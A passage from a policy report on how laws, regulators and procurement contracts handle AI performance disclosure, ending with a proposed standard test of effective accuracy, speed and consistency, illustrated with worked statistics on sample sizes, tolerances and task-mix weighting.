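Most language models reach deployers as general-purpose models or as products built on them, and different rules apply. Article 53 of the EU AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The article requires developers to give companies that build on a model enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of that model. Annex XII lists the minimum information they must provide.

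The list includes the tasks the model is for, the software it needs, its licence, the kinds of input it accepts and the maximum input size, for which the annex gives the length of the context window as an example. The annex doesn't require a success rate, a response time or an effective context length. European law therefore lets developers choose whether to disclose the effective length, although it is more useful than the maximum for long inputs.

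The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that helps developers show they comply. Its documentation form also has a field for the maximum input size but none for benchmark results. It seems reasonable to read Article 53's general duty to explain limitations as already covering a large drop in accuracy on long documents, but each developer would then have to decide how large a drop is worth mentioning and how to measure it.

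Developers of the most powerful models must also document their evaluations in detail, but that documentation is for regulators. Article 53 protects companies that build the model into their own systems. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot to review its contracts isn't in that group, and its use probably isn't high-risk either, so the act gives it almost no right to performance information.

### The US health-software rule

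American law has no general equivalent, but a federal rule on health software goes further than the EU's in one respect. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health records have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply as part of the software, such as a sepsis model like Epic's. These facts cover the tool's purpose, inputs, known risks, fairness, performance and maintenance.

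The rule distinguishes between performance on test data from the same source as the training data and performance on data from a different source. The problem with the first sepsis model was the gap between the developer's figures and outside results, so a hospital that could see both would have had a clear warning. If nobody has validated the tool on outside data, the software can show that this information isn't available, which is also a useful warning.

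Like the AI Act, the rule lets the developer choose the metric and the test. A developer could comply by reporting an AUROC without ever disclosing how many of the tool's alarms are false. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source attributes to reduce the regulatory burden. That would remove the only federal requirement in this area that developers distinguish their own results from results elsewhere. Hospitals could still ask for the information in their contracts, but small hospitals have little power to insist on it.

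### What state laws cover

States have passed a growing number of AI laws, but very few concern ordinary performance. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) surveys the main state AI laws for companies that must comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a transparency report at or before release. According to Pao and colleagues, a system card can serve as this report. Both laws aim to prevent disasters. Neither requires developers to test everyday accuracy or disclose the results, so a developer could comply fully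 without telling a deployer how often its model makes mistakes on invoices.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including where it came from and when they collected it. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while xAI challenges it, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. Workado's customers, for example, would have benefited from knowing that the model behind its detector was trained only on academic writing. But training data is an indirect guide to performance, and two models trained on nearly identical data can perform very differently.

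Colorado came closer to requiring developers to disclose performance. Its 2024 AI act would have made developers of high-risk systems give deployers documents describing the system's known limitations and how they had evaluated its performance. The developer would again have chosen the evaluation. The legislature postponed the act and, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one before the original duties took effect.

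### Deception law as a backstop

Developers can't publish false performance figures, even when they have no duty to publish any. The FTC and state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims about any product, including AI. CEB's *AI Washing*, a guide from a publisher for California lawyers, distinguishes ordinary sales talk, such as calling a product "groundbreaking", from statements of fact that need a reasonable basis, such as calling it 98 percent accurate. Even an accurate figure can mislead if it came from a narrow internal test and customers take it to describe ordinary use. CEB adds that a careful disclaimer in one document doesn't necessarily correct a misleading impression created elsewhere.

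The FTC had an easy case against Workado, which claimed 98 percent accuracy for a detector that testing found to be 53 percent accurate. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. Workado also had to notify customers and keep the evidence behind its claims. The order doesn't specify a test, so Workado can choose any test that supports the claim.

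Such a case would be much harder to bring against a developer that accurately reports a score at maximum effort and discloses the setting in a footnote. A regulator would have to show that customers took the score to describe the default setting, and that the difference mattered to them.

Texas got more detailed terms from Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. The September 2024 settlement lasts five years and carried no fine. Pieces must clearly explain what any metric it uses to market its generative AI products means and how it calculated that metric, or have an independent auditor assess the claim. The company still chooses its test procedure but must show it to buyers, which is more than the EU or state rules clearly require. The settlement binds only Pieces, so its competitors can advertise error rates without explaining them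 until somebody challenges them.

Deception law also works slowly, and only against companies that make claims. Developers can avoid the risk by staying vague, and their lawyers may advise them to. Pao and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which investors accused General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, of misleading them. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4" autonomy. In March 2025 the court let the investors sue over "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines that term, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that the car had no safety driver in it. Pao and colleagues conclude that companies are safer using plain, non-technical language in public until the AI industry agrees on its definitions.

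That advice helps developers but hurts deployers, who need precise claims. It also suggests that a shared definition of a term such as effective context length would make deception law more useful, because courts could test claims against it. But developers might simply stop using the term unless the law also required them to publish the figure.

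## What can buyers require through procurement?

No statute tells a developer how accurately its system must read one city's building permits, but the city can put that in a contract. A contract can describe the buyer's workload, give the buyer access to test the system on it, and set a remedy if the system misses its declared value. A law has to suit every deployer, so the disclosure duties in force or on the way leave the choice of test to the developer. (The vendor that signs the contract may be the developer itself or a company that builds on another developer's model.)

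The description of the test workload matters as much as the declared accuracy. Suppose a system reads 95 percent of typed invoices correctly and 70 percent of scanned ones. A vendor whose test invoices are 80 percent typed can honestly declare 90 percent accuracy, but a buyer with equal numbers of each will get 82.5 percent. The vendor hasn't broken a promise unless the contract applies the declared value to the buyer's own mix.

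### What vendors disclose when buyers only ask

The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions include how the vendor measures performance and what results it gets. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 sheets that vendors submitted by October 2025. Two reviewers scored the answers on a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

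Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 sheets got the top score on that. But 21 sheets contained no performance results (another passage of the study puts the number with the lowest score at 22). Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell from this what the tasks were or how many there were. None of the reported results came from a public dataset. Several vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, including a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

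Some government officials used the sheets as an introduction to the product, and one said in an interview that they didn't care how it worked as long as it solved the problem. Others tried to judge quality, found the vendors' answers too vague, and relied instead on certificates such as SOC 2, which covers a company's security controls but not whether an AI system's answers are right. The sheets were most useful as a list of things to ask about. If a vendor wrote that it controlled bias through human review, for example, an agency could ask what the reviewers did.

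The vendors wrote so little because they expected their answers to become public under records laws and reach competitors, and because those that built on someone else's model often didn't know the details themselves. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets are useful for starting a conversation but can't support a rigorous evaluation, and that governments should add audits, pilots or tests of their own. They suspect that compulsory disclosure would run into many of the same problems, but the study can't confirm this because no vendor in it faced a penalty for a vague answer.

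Testing avoids the vendors' main objection because a buyer can count correct answers without learning anything about how the system produces them. An official who only cares about solving the problem also needs to know that count.

### US federal purchasing rules

The White House budget office issued two memos on AI in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Before deploying "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine decisions about people's rights or benefits, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world. An agency without access to the model itself can send the service questions and check the answers. Agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, as National Law Review explains.

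The office's second memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost. It also includes directives on monitoring performance and avoiding dependence on one vendor, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. A third memo, from December 2025, tells agencies that buy language models to ask for basic documents, such as a model or system card. None of the three memos sets a success rate or a test procedure.

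The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, has gone further. Its clause on language models took effect as a policy on October 19, 2026, and applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run its own automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and may suspend use at any time. The contractor must also report any material change that degrades performance within seven days of identifying it. Vendors' standard terms often disclaim any promise of accuracy, but the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

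The government can run these tests on the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. This would catch a low effort setting or a compressed model, which a demonstration on the vendor's own servers might miss.

But the clause contains no declared value, so if an agency measures a success rate of 80 percent, whether that counts as a failure depends on what the agency wrote into its order. GSA also runs USAi, a platform launched in August 2025 where agencies can try several developers' models before buying. USAi can help an agency choose a model, but a good result there doesn't commit the vendor to anything.

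### The EU's model clauses

The EU's model contract clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025, are voluntary terms that public buyers can attach to a contract. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The full version turns the AI Act's requirements into contractual promises, and the parties record the system's accuracy levels and metrics in an annex. A public buyer can therefore hold a vendor to a declared accuracy level before the Act's high-risk duties begin.

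However, the clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A buyer that wants to enforce a performance claim has to add an acceptance test to the European terms, which already provide a declared value. The American terms provide a right to test, but the buyer has to add the declared value.

### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a vendor declares a 90 percent success rate, and the buyer runs 200 of its own tasks before paying. Even if the claim is true, the score will vary with the tasks that happen to be in the sample. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a success rate p on n tasks is:

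margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.9 and n at 200, the margin is 4.2 points, so a system that really succeeds 90 percent of the time will usually score between 86 and 94 percent. A score of 87 percent is therefore consistent with the vendor's claim, but a score of 80 percent refutes it, because such a system would score that low less than once in 10,000 tests.

The contract can therefore specify that the system fails if it completes 171 or fewer of the 200 tasks. The table shows how often systems of different quality would fail this test and a similar one with 800 tasks, where the cut-off is 703.

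| True success rate | Chance of failing with 200 tasks | Chance of failing with 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 3% |
| 87% | 29% | 78% |
| 85% | 61% | 99% |
| 80% | 98% | nearly 100% |

The smaller test protects an honest vendor and catches large overstatements, but a system that scores five points below the vendor's claim would still pass about four times in ten. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks.

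A score of 87 percent doesn't confirm the 90 percent claim either, since it is compatible with true rates from about 82 to 91 percent. A buyer that can't accept anything below 85 percent could put the burden of proof on the vendor by requiring 179 successes out of 200. A system with a true rate of 85 percent would pass only about 4 percent of the time. But a system with a true rate of 90 percent would fail about a third of the time, so vendors would either refuse the term or charge for the risk. For most purchases the first rule seems fairer, and the buyer can test on more tasks if a small shortfall would be expensive.

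These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. A buyer learns less from 200 invoices from five suppliers than from 200 invoices that each come from a different supplier, because a system that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread it every time. Running 20 tasks ten times each would help the buyer estimate pass^k, but it isn't a substitute for running 200 different tasks.

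### Who picks the tasks

Drawing the tasks at random from the buyer's recent records, under rules that both sides have signed, prevents either side from skewing the selection. If the vendor picked the tasks, the buyer would again be relying on a headline figure, while a buyer with free choice could pick the hardest cases and demand a discount. The contract should also define success and name who marks the answers, because 200 tasks are of little use if the parties then argue about 30 of them.

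The vendor needs some examples to set the system up properly. The buyer can provide 50 typical tasks for this and draw the 200 test tasks separately, after the vendor has finished.

Keeping the test tasks unseen is harder when the model runs on the vendor's servers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of its clause, treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors may not use to train or improve models. The buyer can also withhold the answers and mix test tasks with ordinary work, making the tests hard for the vendor or the model to detect. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft let the government test without warning. The government would have had to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited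 biased output as grounds for acting against a contractor.

Industry groups objected to the secrecy. BSA, which represents software companies, asked the government to use widely available evaluation methods instead of its own undisclosed ones. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, asked for a fixed, general description of the benchmarks when the contract is signed, plus a period to correct any failure. ACT's request is reasonable because a vendor can't price a promise without knowing what it will have to do. BSA's is riskier for buyers because models are most likely to have trained on widely available benchmarks. A buyer can publish the type of tasks, their proportions and the marking rules while keeping the actual tasks secret.

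### Retesting after an update

When a model passes a buyer's test at delivery, the result applies only to the version tested. GSA's clause calls for contractors to use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days before a major version change and at least 15 days before a minor one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private buyers to ask for the same access and to compare the two models' failed tasks, speed and cost per completed task.

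A buyer with access to both models can detect smaller differences by running the same fresh tasks on each. Suppose the old model completes 180 of 200 tasks and the new one 168. If each model had been given different tasks, the six-point drop would be within the margin of error. With the same tasks, the buyer can focus on those that only one model completed. Suppose the new model fails 16 tasks that the old one completed and completes 4 that the old one failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time, so the buyer has good grounds to object to the update.

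The vendor may not control when a model is retired. If another company retires the underlying model, GSA's contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Those 61 days were enough for a 30-day evaluation if the buyer heard promptly and had its tasks ready. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tool to shut down on November 30 too, so a buyer that relied on it also had to replace its testing software.

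Some changes happen without a new model name, and the vendor may not notice them. GSA's seven-day deadline starts only when the contractor identifies the change. A buyer that repeats a small test every month can find the problem without waiting for the vendor.

### Price reductions and exit rights

Reducing the price in proportion to the shortfall undercompensates the buyer when a system misses its declared value. Suppose a buyer pays $100,000 a year for a system that handles 50,000 tasks, and each error costs $4 to correct. At the declared accuracy of 90 percent, errors cost $20,000 a year. At 80 percent, they cost $40,000. A proportional reduction (1 − 80/90) takes about $11,000 off the fee, a little over half of the extra $20,000. A $4 credit for each error above the declared rate would cover the whole loss, and the contract could cap the total credit so that the vendor knows its maximum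 liability.

Such credits would also give vendors a reason to declare 82 percent instead of an inflated 90, because they would expect to pay for every excess error. The buyer would then have a more accurate number before signing.

The buyer needs to be able to end the contract when the shortfall is too large for a discount to fix. GSA's clause makes a contractor liable for the cost of removing its system after a termination for cause, up to 25 percent of the affected order. The June draft imposed this liability only after the contractor received written notice and failed to correct the problem, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Giving the contractor a chance to correct the problem is fair, because the cause may be a setting that takes an hour to change. But the buyer has to retest the system on new tasks,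 or the contractor could fix only the ones it failed.

An exit right is worth little if the buyer can't move its work elsewhere. The contract should therefore also let the buyer export its data in a standard format and keep using the system while setting up a replacement.

### Small buyers

Few buyers can negotiate as GSA does, and even GSA had to weaken its testing requirement. Under its March draft, contractors "must provide" the tools for automated testing, while the final clause requires only best efforts. Zava recommends the structure of the clause to private buyers but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A town of 20,000 people that wants a large developer's chatbot will probably have to accept the standard terms or go without.

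Agencies are also short of staff. People on both sides of procurement told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. An acceptance test requires less technical knowledge because the employees who do the work can mark the results, but marking 200 tasks at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. That is reasonable for a system that will handle 50,000 tasks a year but hard to justify for one that a few employees use to draft letters.

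The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 member organisations. If each ran its own 200-task test of the same product, together they would spend about 20,000 hours on marking, or roughly ten years of one person's work, and they would have to repeat it after every update. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments share their experience with products. Towns with similar permit forms could go further by pooling their tasks, running one large test and negotiating together. Buyers whose work differs more would need a shared test procedure, so that each could see which published results came from work like its own.

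## What would a standard test of effective AI performance contain?

A standard test has to suit many deployers and still resemble the work each of them does. A hospital or law firm could learn very little from a town's test of a system on its own building permits. The test's designers have to decide whose work to base the tasks on, which settings to use and how far off a developer's figure can be before it counts as wrong.

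### Choosing the work

The designers first choose a class of use. A test of "office work" would be too broad for its average to describe any particular office, while testing every type of form separately would require too many tests. A sensible class is one where deployers want the same result and lose roughly the same amount from an error, such as answering questions about a company's documents or handling refund requests.

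People must also be able to agree on which answers are right. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance describes automated benchmarks as working best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Reading invoices fits that description, but giving advice on business strategy doesn't. Leaving strategy advice off the label would be better than giving it a meaningless score.

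NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, proposes nearly the opposite of a shared test, a four-stage method for building an assessment around one organisation's goals. Such an assessment should predict that organisation's results better than any common test, but its scores can't be compared with those from another organisation's assessment. A deployer choosing among 20 systems could use a shared test to narrow them to three, then test those three on its own work.

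Once the designers have chosen a class of use, they need a representative load, and the obvious source is the requests deployers actually send to AI systems. Developers and deployers can fairly object that those records are private. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a way around this for tests of speed. The research firm's benchmark replays 393 programming sessions recorded with users' consent. Software replaces every prompt, piece of code and tool result with dummy text of the same length, but keeps the timing of each request and the pattern of repeated text.

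The median request in those sessions had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output. A speed test that used short questions would not have measured performance on requests like these. The sample isn't fully representative, because the sessions came from volunteers and SemiAnalysis left out any with fewer than 20 requests.

Dummy text can't be used to test accuracy, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, because it contains no questions to answer. Deployers could instead release statistics about their work, such as how many of their documents are scans and how often two drafts contradict each other. The test's designers could then write or license tasks with the same features in the same proportions. To check how well these tasks match real work, a few deployers could run several systems on their real records and release only the scores. If the systems averaged 85 on the designers' tasks and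 75 on the real records, the designers' tasks would be too easy.

### Fixing the configuration

The test should use the settings a customer gets by default: the standard effort level, the usual safeguards and the ordinary servers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the EU, asks testers to record the effort setting, the hosting provider and whether safeguards were on. These records let a careful reader notice when two scores came from different settings, but readers wouldn't need to check for this if every test used the defaults.

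A developer could raise the default effort just before the test, but its customers would then pay more and wait longer. The label would show this if it listed the time and cost per task beside the score. A developer that wanted to advertise its highest setting could declare a second value for it.

Instructions are harder to standardise, because models respond differently to the same wording. The International Network points out that a model's poor performance with one prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. It recommends scoring every model the same way but letting the choice of prompts depend on the purpose of the test.

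In a test of effective performance, who should write the instructions seems to depend on who writes them in real use. Employees who use a chat assistant type whatever comes to mind, so every system should be tested on the same sample of employees' wordings. A company that builds software on a model usually has engineers who refine the instructions for months, so for that use the model's developer should be free to write its own, as long as it publishes them for customers to copy and refines them on practice tasks that don't appear in the test. The network calls tuning on the test tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

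### Testing under several conditions

One set of ordinary tasks would miss most of the shortfalls that deployers run into. The test could add four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the tester does | What the label shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Uses typical inputs and clear requests | Success rate, time and cost per task |
| Long input | Uses long files, including near-copies that disagree | Success rate at each length |
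| Peak traffic | Sends tasks at the busiest hours | Time within which 90 percent of tasks finish |
| Repeated runs | Runs each task five times | Share of tasks that succeed every time (pass^5) |
| Unclear requests | Leaves out details, as real users do | Success rate if the system may ask one question first |

Traffic matters more than it may seem, because waiting times don't rise in proportion to load. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random:

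average time per request = processing time ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

A request that needs two seconds of processing takes four seconds to complete on average when the server is 50 percent busy, 20 seconds at 90 percent and 40 seconds at 95 percent. AI servers handle many requests at once, so the real numbers differ, but the curve has the same shape. *MLPerf Endpoints*, from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the best-known speed tests for AI hardware, states that latency "always explodes as utilization peaks".

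A recent result shows how much the number of simultaneous requests can affect performance. With five requests at a time, an NVIDIA Vera Rubin system produced 161 tokens a second for each user, and 90 percent of answers began within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests at a time, the same type of system produced 61 times as many tokens in total, but each user got only about 32 a second, and it took 9.2 seconds for 90 percent of answers to begin. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) observes that only one of these numbers tends to be repeated elsewhere.

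Testers are most tempted to skip repeated runs, because each one costs as much as the first. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that NIST's draft guidance treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Rabanser, Kapoor and their Princeton colleagues want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a system keeps failing the same tasks or fails different ones each time. That requirement seems right for a label meant for deployers.

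The same researchers object that an accuracy score counts every failure equally, whether the agent used the wrong format or deleted a database. A label could list severe failures separately, but the test would support only limited claims about them. A tester who sees no severe failures in 1,000 tasks can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent.

Changing one condition at a time takes five sets of runs, while testing every combination of the four harder conditions would take 16. The smaller design is enough only if the conditions don't make each other worse. That is doubtful for long inputs at peak traffic, because long inputs use up memory that a busy server needs for its other users. The designers could test that pair together and leave out the other combinations.

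### Reporting the results and weighting them

Take an invented document assistant that answers 92 percent of questions correctly on short files, 84 percent on medium ones and 70 percent on long ones. If 60 percent of a firm's questions concern short files, 30 percent medium and 10 percent long, its expected score is:

0.60 × 92 + 0.30 × 84 + 0.10 × 70 = 87.4

Another firm's questions are 20 percent short, 30 percent medium and 50 percent long:

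0.20 × 92 + 0.30 × 84 + 0.50 × 70 = 78.6

With the same product and settings, the second firm will get 21.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.6, or 70 percent more. Both summaries are correct, but they describe different firms.

A single official mix would do more harm than giving the second firm an optimistic forecast, because it could also lead the firm to the wrong product. Suppose there is a rival, also invented, that is slightly worse on short files and much better on long ones:

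| Invented system | Short | Medium | Long | 60/30/10 mix | 20/30/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 92 | 84 | 70 | **87.4** | 78.6 |
| Rival | 88 | 84 | 80 | 86.0 | **82.8** |

A label based on the first mix would rank the first assistant higher, so the second firm would buy it and get 4.2 more wrong answers per 100 than with the rival. If medium files stay at 30 percent of the work, the rival is better for every firm with more than 20 percent long files.

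A single number works tolerably well for cars because most drivers face some mix of cold mornings and fast roads, which EPA's five-test method can average. Deployers are more specialised, so a litigation practice may handle almost entirely long files while a help desk handles almost none. Assuming the same mix for both would repeat the problem with plug-in hybrids, whose official emissions depend heavily on an assumed share of electric driving.

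The label should therefore show the separate scores prominently. A weighted summary can go beside them for buyers who don't know their own mix, and a simple online calculator could serve those who do. Deployers would need to calculate their mix by counting tasks, not pages. If short, medium and long files run to 2, 20 and 200 pages, the 60/30/10 mix by number of questions is 74 percent long files by number of pages. A firm that entered the page shares would get a performance forecast far too low.

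The rules should also require developers to publish their results for every test condition together, because a common test doesn't prevent selective advertising if sellers can choose which parts to enter. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that after MLCommons released a round of hardware results in April 2026, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel each highlighted different measures and configurations, so the results were only partly comparable.

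### Margins of error and tolerances

A score can describe how well a system does on the benchmark's own questions or how well it would do on other questions like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The average score may be the same for both, but the margin of error isn't. If n is the number of tasks and k the number of runs of each, the usual 95 percent margins are:

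margin for the same tasks = 1.96 × √(W ÷ nk)

margin for similar tasks = 1.96 × √(B ÷ n + W ÷ nk)

W measures how much results vary between runs of the same task, and B how much the success rate varies from one task to another. Suppose an invented system always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and succeeds a quarter of the time on the rest. Its overall success rate is 85 percent, W is 0.0375 and B is 0.09. The margins are then:

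| Test | Total runs | Margin for the same tasks | Margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, once each | 200 | 2.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 200 tasks, five times each | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 tasks, once each | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |

A deployer will never give the system the benchmark's exact questions, so the relevant interval is the one in the last column. Running the same 200 tasks five times barely narrows that interval, while running 1,000 different tasks once each more than halves it. Calculating pass^5 for the label still requires repeated runs. A reasonable compromise would be to run 1,000 tasks once and repeat 200 of them four more times.

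The tolerance for official retests is a separate choice. Because both the original test and the retest have a margin of error, results from two tests of 1,000 tasks each can differ by about three points (√2 × 2.2) even when nothing is wrong. With 200 tasks run once each, the difference could be seven points. A regulator that uses a smaller test therefore has to accept larger overstatements.

The rules should forbid a developer from declaring a higher result than it measured, so that it can't use the tolerance to declare 88 after measuring 85. The EU similarly reserves its appliance tolerances for the authorities' own checks. The developer should also have to register each official test before it starts. Otherwise it could run the test ten times and declare the best result, much as Hyundai and Kia picked their best runs on the track.

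### Keeping the figures current

The declared value would go into a public registry, along with the model version, the settings, the date and the edition of the test. The most common technical objection is that AI systems change too quickly for a declared value to stay accurate. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software updates alone raised the speed of the company's systems by up to 1.6 times between the April and September 2026 rounds of MLPerf tests. A speed declared in April could have been badly out of date by September.

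MLCommons used to publish each suite's results on a fixed schedule, twice a year for its main speed test. MLCommons (2026) says it designed its newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, for rolling submissions because major models now appear every few weeks. Companies can publish results at any time but still have to go through peer review and audit.

The same arrangement would suit accuracy. A developer would run the full test for each new model or new default setting, and repeat a small part of it each month to catch unannounced changes. Running 1,000 tasks in each of the ordinary, long-input and unclear conditions, plus the repeated runs, would take roughly 4,000 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.53 per task at medium effort in Cursor's tests, and at that rate the computing would cost about $14,000. That is slightly more than the most expensive laboratory tests of a single appliance, and trivial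 for a company that trains large models. Marking could cost more. Another AI model can mark most of the answers, but the International Network advises checking its marks against people's judgments on a representative sample.

Someone other than the developer then has to retest some of the systems. The tester should buy an ordinary account without announcing itself, so that it gets the same service as other customers. It should use new tasks and vary the conditions slightly, because ANTICSS caught manipulated appliances that way. A score far below the declared value might also result from a tester's mistake or a badly configured host, so the tester should look for the cause before accusing anyone.

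NIST has started a programme that could eventually do some of this. It tests models on hidden data in an isolated environment, which keeps the questions out of training data. But developers take part voluntarily, and the first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, which are very different from reading contracts.

Monitoring in use is harder for AI than for cars. A fuel meter records all the fuel a car burns, but an AI system's logs record only the time and cost of an answer, and someone has to decide whether the answer was right. A panel of deployers could do this for a sample of tasks. If 40 deployers each marked 50 randomly chosen tasks a month, at ten minutes a task, each would spend about eight hours a month and together they would produce 2,000 results. They would also need to report the kinds of tasks they marked, so that a drop in scores caused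 by harder tasks wasn't mistaken for a worse system.

Finally, the test needs an expiry date. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks being created and solved "with clockwork regularity". Once every leading system scores 97 or 98, the differences between them are smaller than the margin of error. The test could be revised every year, or sooner if most systems pass 95, which would be far quicker than the EU's appliance reviews. Each edition should have its own name, as SEER2 does, and testers should run several older systems on both the old and new editions.

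### What existing schemes provide

MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* comes closest to a standard test of speed under load. In its server test, requests arrive at random intervals, as they would from real customers. The score is the highest request rate a system can handle while 99 percent of requests stay within a time limit. For the language model DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA lists the limits as two seconds until the answer starts and 80 milliseconds per token after that. The system must also keep at least 99 percent of the full-precision model's accuracy. This accuracy rule is a good one for any AI test, because it stops companies from heavily compressing a model to make it faster.

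MLPerf Endpoints comes closer to testing what deployers buy. It can test any service that accepts requests over a network, including a cloud company's. It reports performance at a range of loads instead of a single peak, and MLCommons plots only the loads that a company ran, because performance can collapse between two measured points. Buyers likewise shouldn't estimate accuracy on long inputs by interpolating between the lengths tested.

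The first full version of Endpoints uses coding and enterprise workflows. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the median context in its longer sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Endpoints also runs SWE-bench Verified separately to check whether faster serving lowers the quality of the work. This is better than no check, but OpenAI has abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks and contamination.

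Even a good speed test can allow flattering comparisons. NVIDIA advertises that its new system produces over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as its predecessor when each user gets at least 50 tokens a second. In the runs it compared, 90 percent of answers began within 4.7 seconds on the new system and within 2.3 seconds on the old one. The comparison matched the systems on the speed of the answer but not on the wait before it, so a label should hold both constant.

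MLPerf also departs from the rule about default settings, because companies may tune their systems separately for each load, which a cloud host with thousands of customers can't always do. The test reveals little about how well a model does a deployer's work, since it was built to compare the machines that run models.

NIST's draft and the International Network's guidance give advice on how to test accuracy. They cover most of what a good test procedure needs, including margins of error, records of the settings and protection against cheating. But they are voluntary, and they don't specify the tasks, weights or tolerances, so two testers could follow the advice and still publish scores that a buyer can't compare. The network's guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, though it points to other sources on agents.

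*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard that sets out what a developer should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer gives a model report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 to find where small changes would help readers most.

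A STREAM score measures how well a developer has described its tests, so a developer with terrible results could get full marks by describing them clearly. The format would still be easy to adapt to reports of ordinary performance. Its criteria could include whether a model card gives the default effort, the number of runs and the success rate on long inputs. Buyers could use these criteria well before anyone had agreed on a common test.

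AI Energy Score is the scheme that most closely resembles an appliance label. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, launched it with Salesforce and other partners in 2025. It measures how much electricity a model uses for a fixed number of requests on one standard type of chip. Tasks such as summarising text and generating images have separate categories, and each model gets one to five stars relative to others in its category. The scheme gets several of the steps right, since it tests each class of use separately and runs every model under the same conditions. But the stars don't depend on the quality of the answers, so a small model that summarises badly can earn more stars than a larger one that summarises well. The standard chip may also differ from the one a deployer's host uses.

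Formal standards are less advanced. The European committees working on the AI Act's requirements have been drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, with separate work on how to evaluate language and image systems. Such standards can fix definitions and methods for a decade, so they are a poor place to keep test questions, which might last a year. It would make more sense for a standard to define terms such as effective context length and for a body like MLCommons or NIST to maintain the test questions.

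### Broadband speeds: measuring customers instead

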